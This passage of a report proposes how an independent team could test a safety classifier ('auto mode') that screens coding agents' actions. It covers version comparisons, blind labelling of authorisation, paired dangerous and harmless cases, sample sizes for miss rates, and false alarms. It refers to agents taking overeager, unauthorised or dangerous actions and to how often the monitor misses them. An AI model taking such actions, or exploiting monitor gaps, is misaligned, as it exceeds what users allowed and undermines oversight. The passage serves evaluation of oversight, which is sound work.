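An independent team could test these explanations by running the launch version and the current version of auto mode on the same cases, including Anthropic's real overeager actions, the ambiguous requests from April and the dangerous commands from August. If the current version missed far fewer of the April cases than the launch version, updates would explain part of the improvement. If both versions missed most of them, the easier cases in August would be the better explanation.

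Reviewers should label each action without knowing auto mode's verdict, once by the fixed rule and once by their own judgement of what the user wanted. Comparing the miss rates under the two sets of labels would show how much they depend on the definition of authorisation. The team should also pair every dangerous case with a matching safe one. For a hidden danger, the safe case could use a harmless tool, as in YoloFS-Ext. For an ambiguous request, it could contain the same command with a message that clearly authorises it. A monitor that simply blocked more would catch more of the dangerous cases but wrongly block more of the safe ones.

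*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a larger benchmark by some of the researchers behind the April test, could supply many of the ambiguous cases. It has 2,208 prompts across 69 kinds of task and changes only the wording of the request, keeping the environment, tools and scoring the same. Prompts for the same task are closely related, so the precision of the results depends more on the number of tasks than on the number of prompts. Estimating a miss rate near 17% to within about three percentage points would take roughly 600 independent dangerous actions, more than ten times Anthropic's 52.

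The test should record whether each action reached the classifier and which stage cleared it. It should also measure false alarms on ordinary customer sessions, because the harmless twins are designed to resemble dangerous cases, so false alarms on them would overstate how often the monitor interrupts normal work. Reviewers should sample dangerous actions from live sessions to estimate how common each type is. The team could then weight each type's miss rate by its frequency and give customers an overall miss rate for work like theirs.
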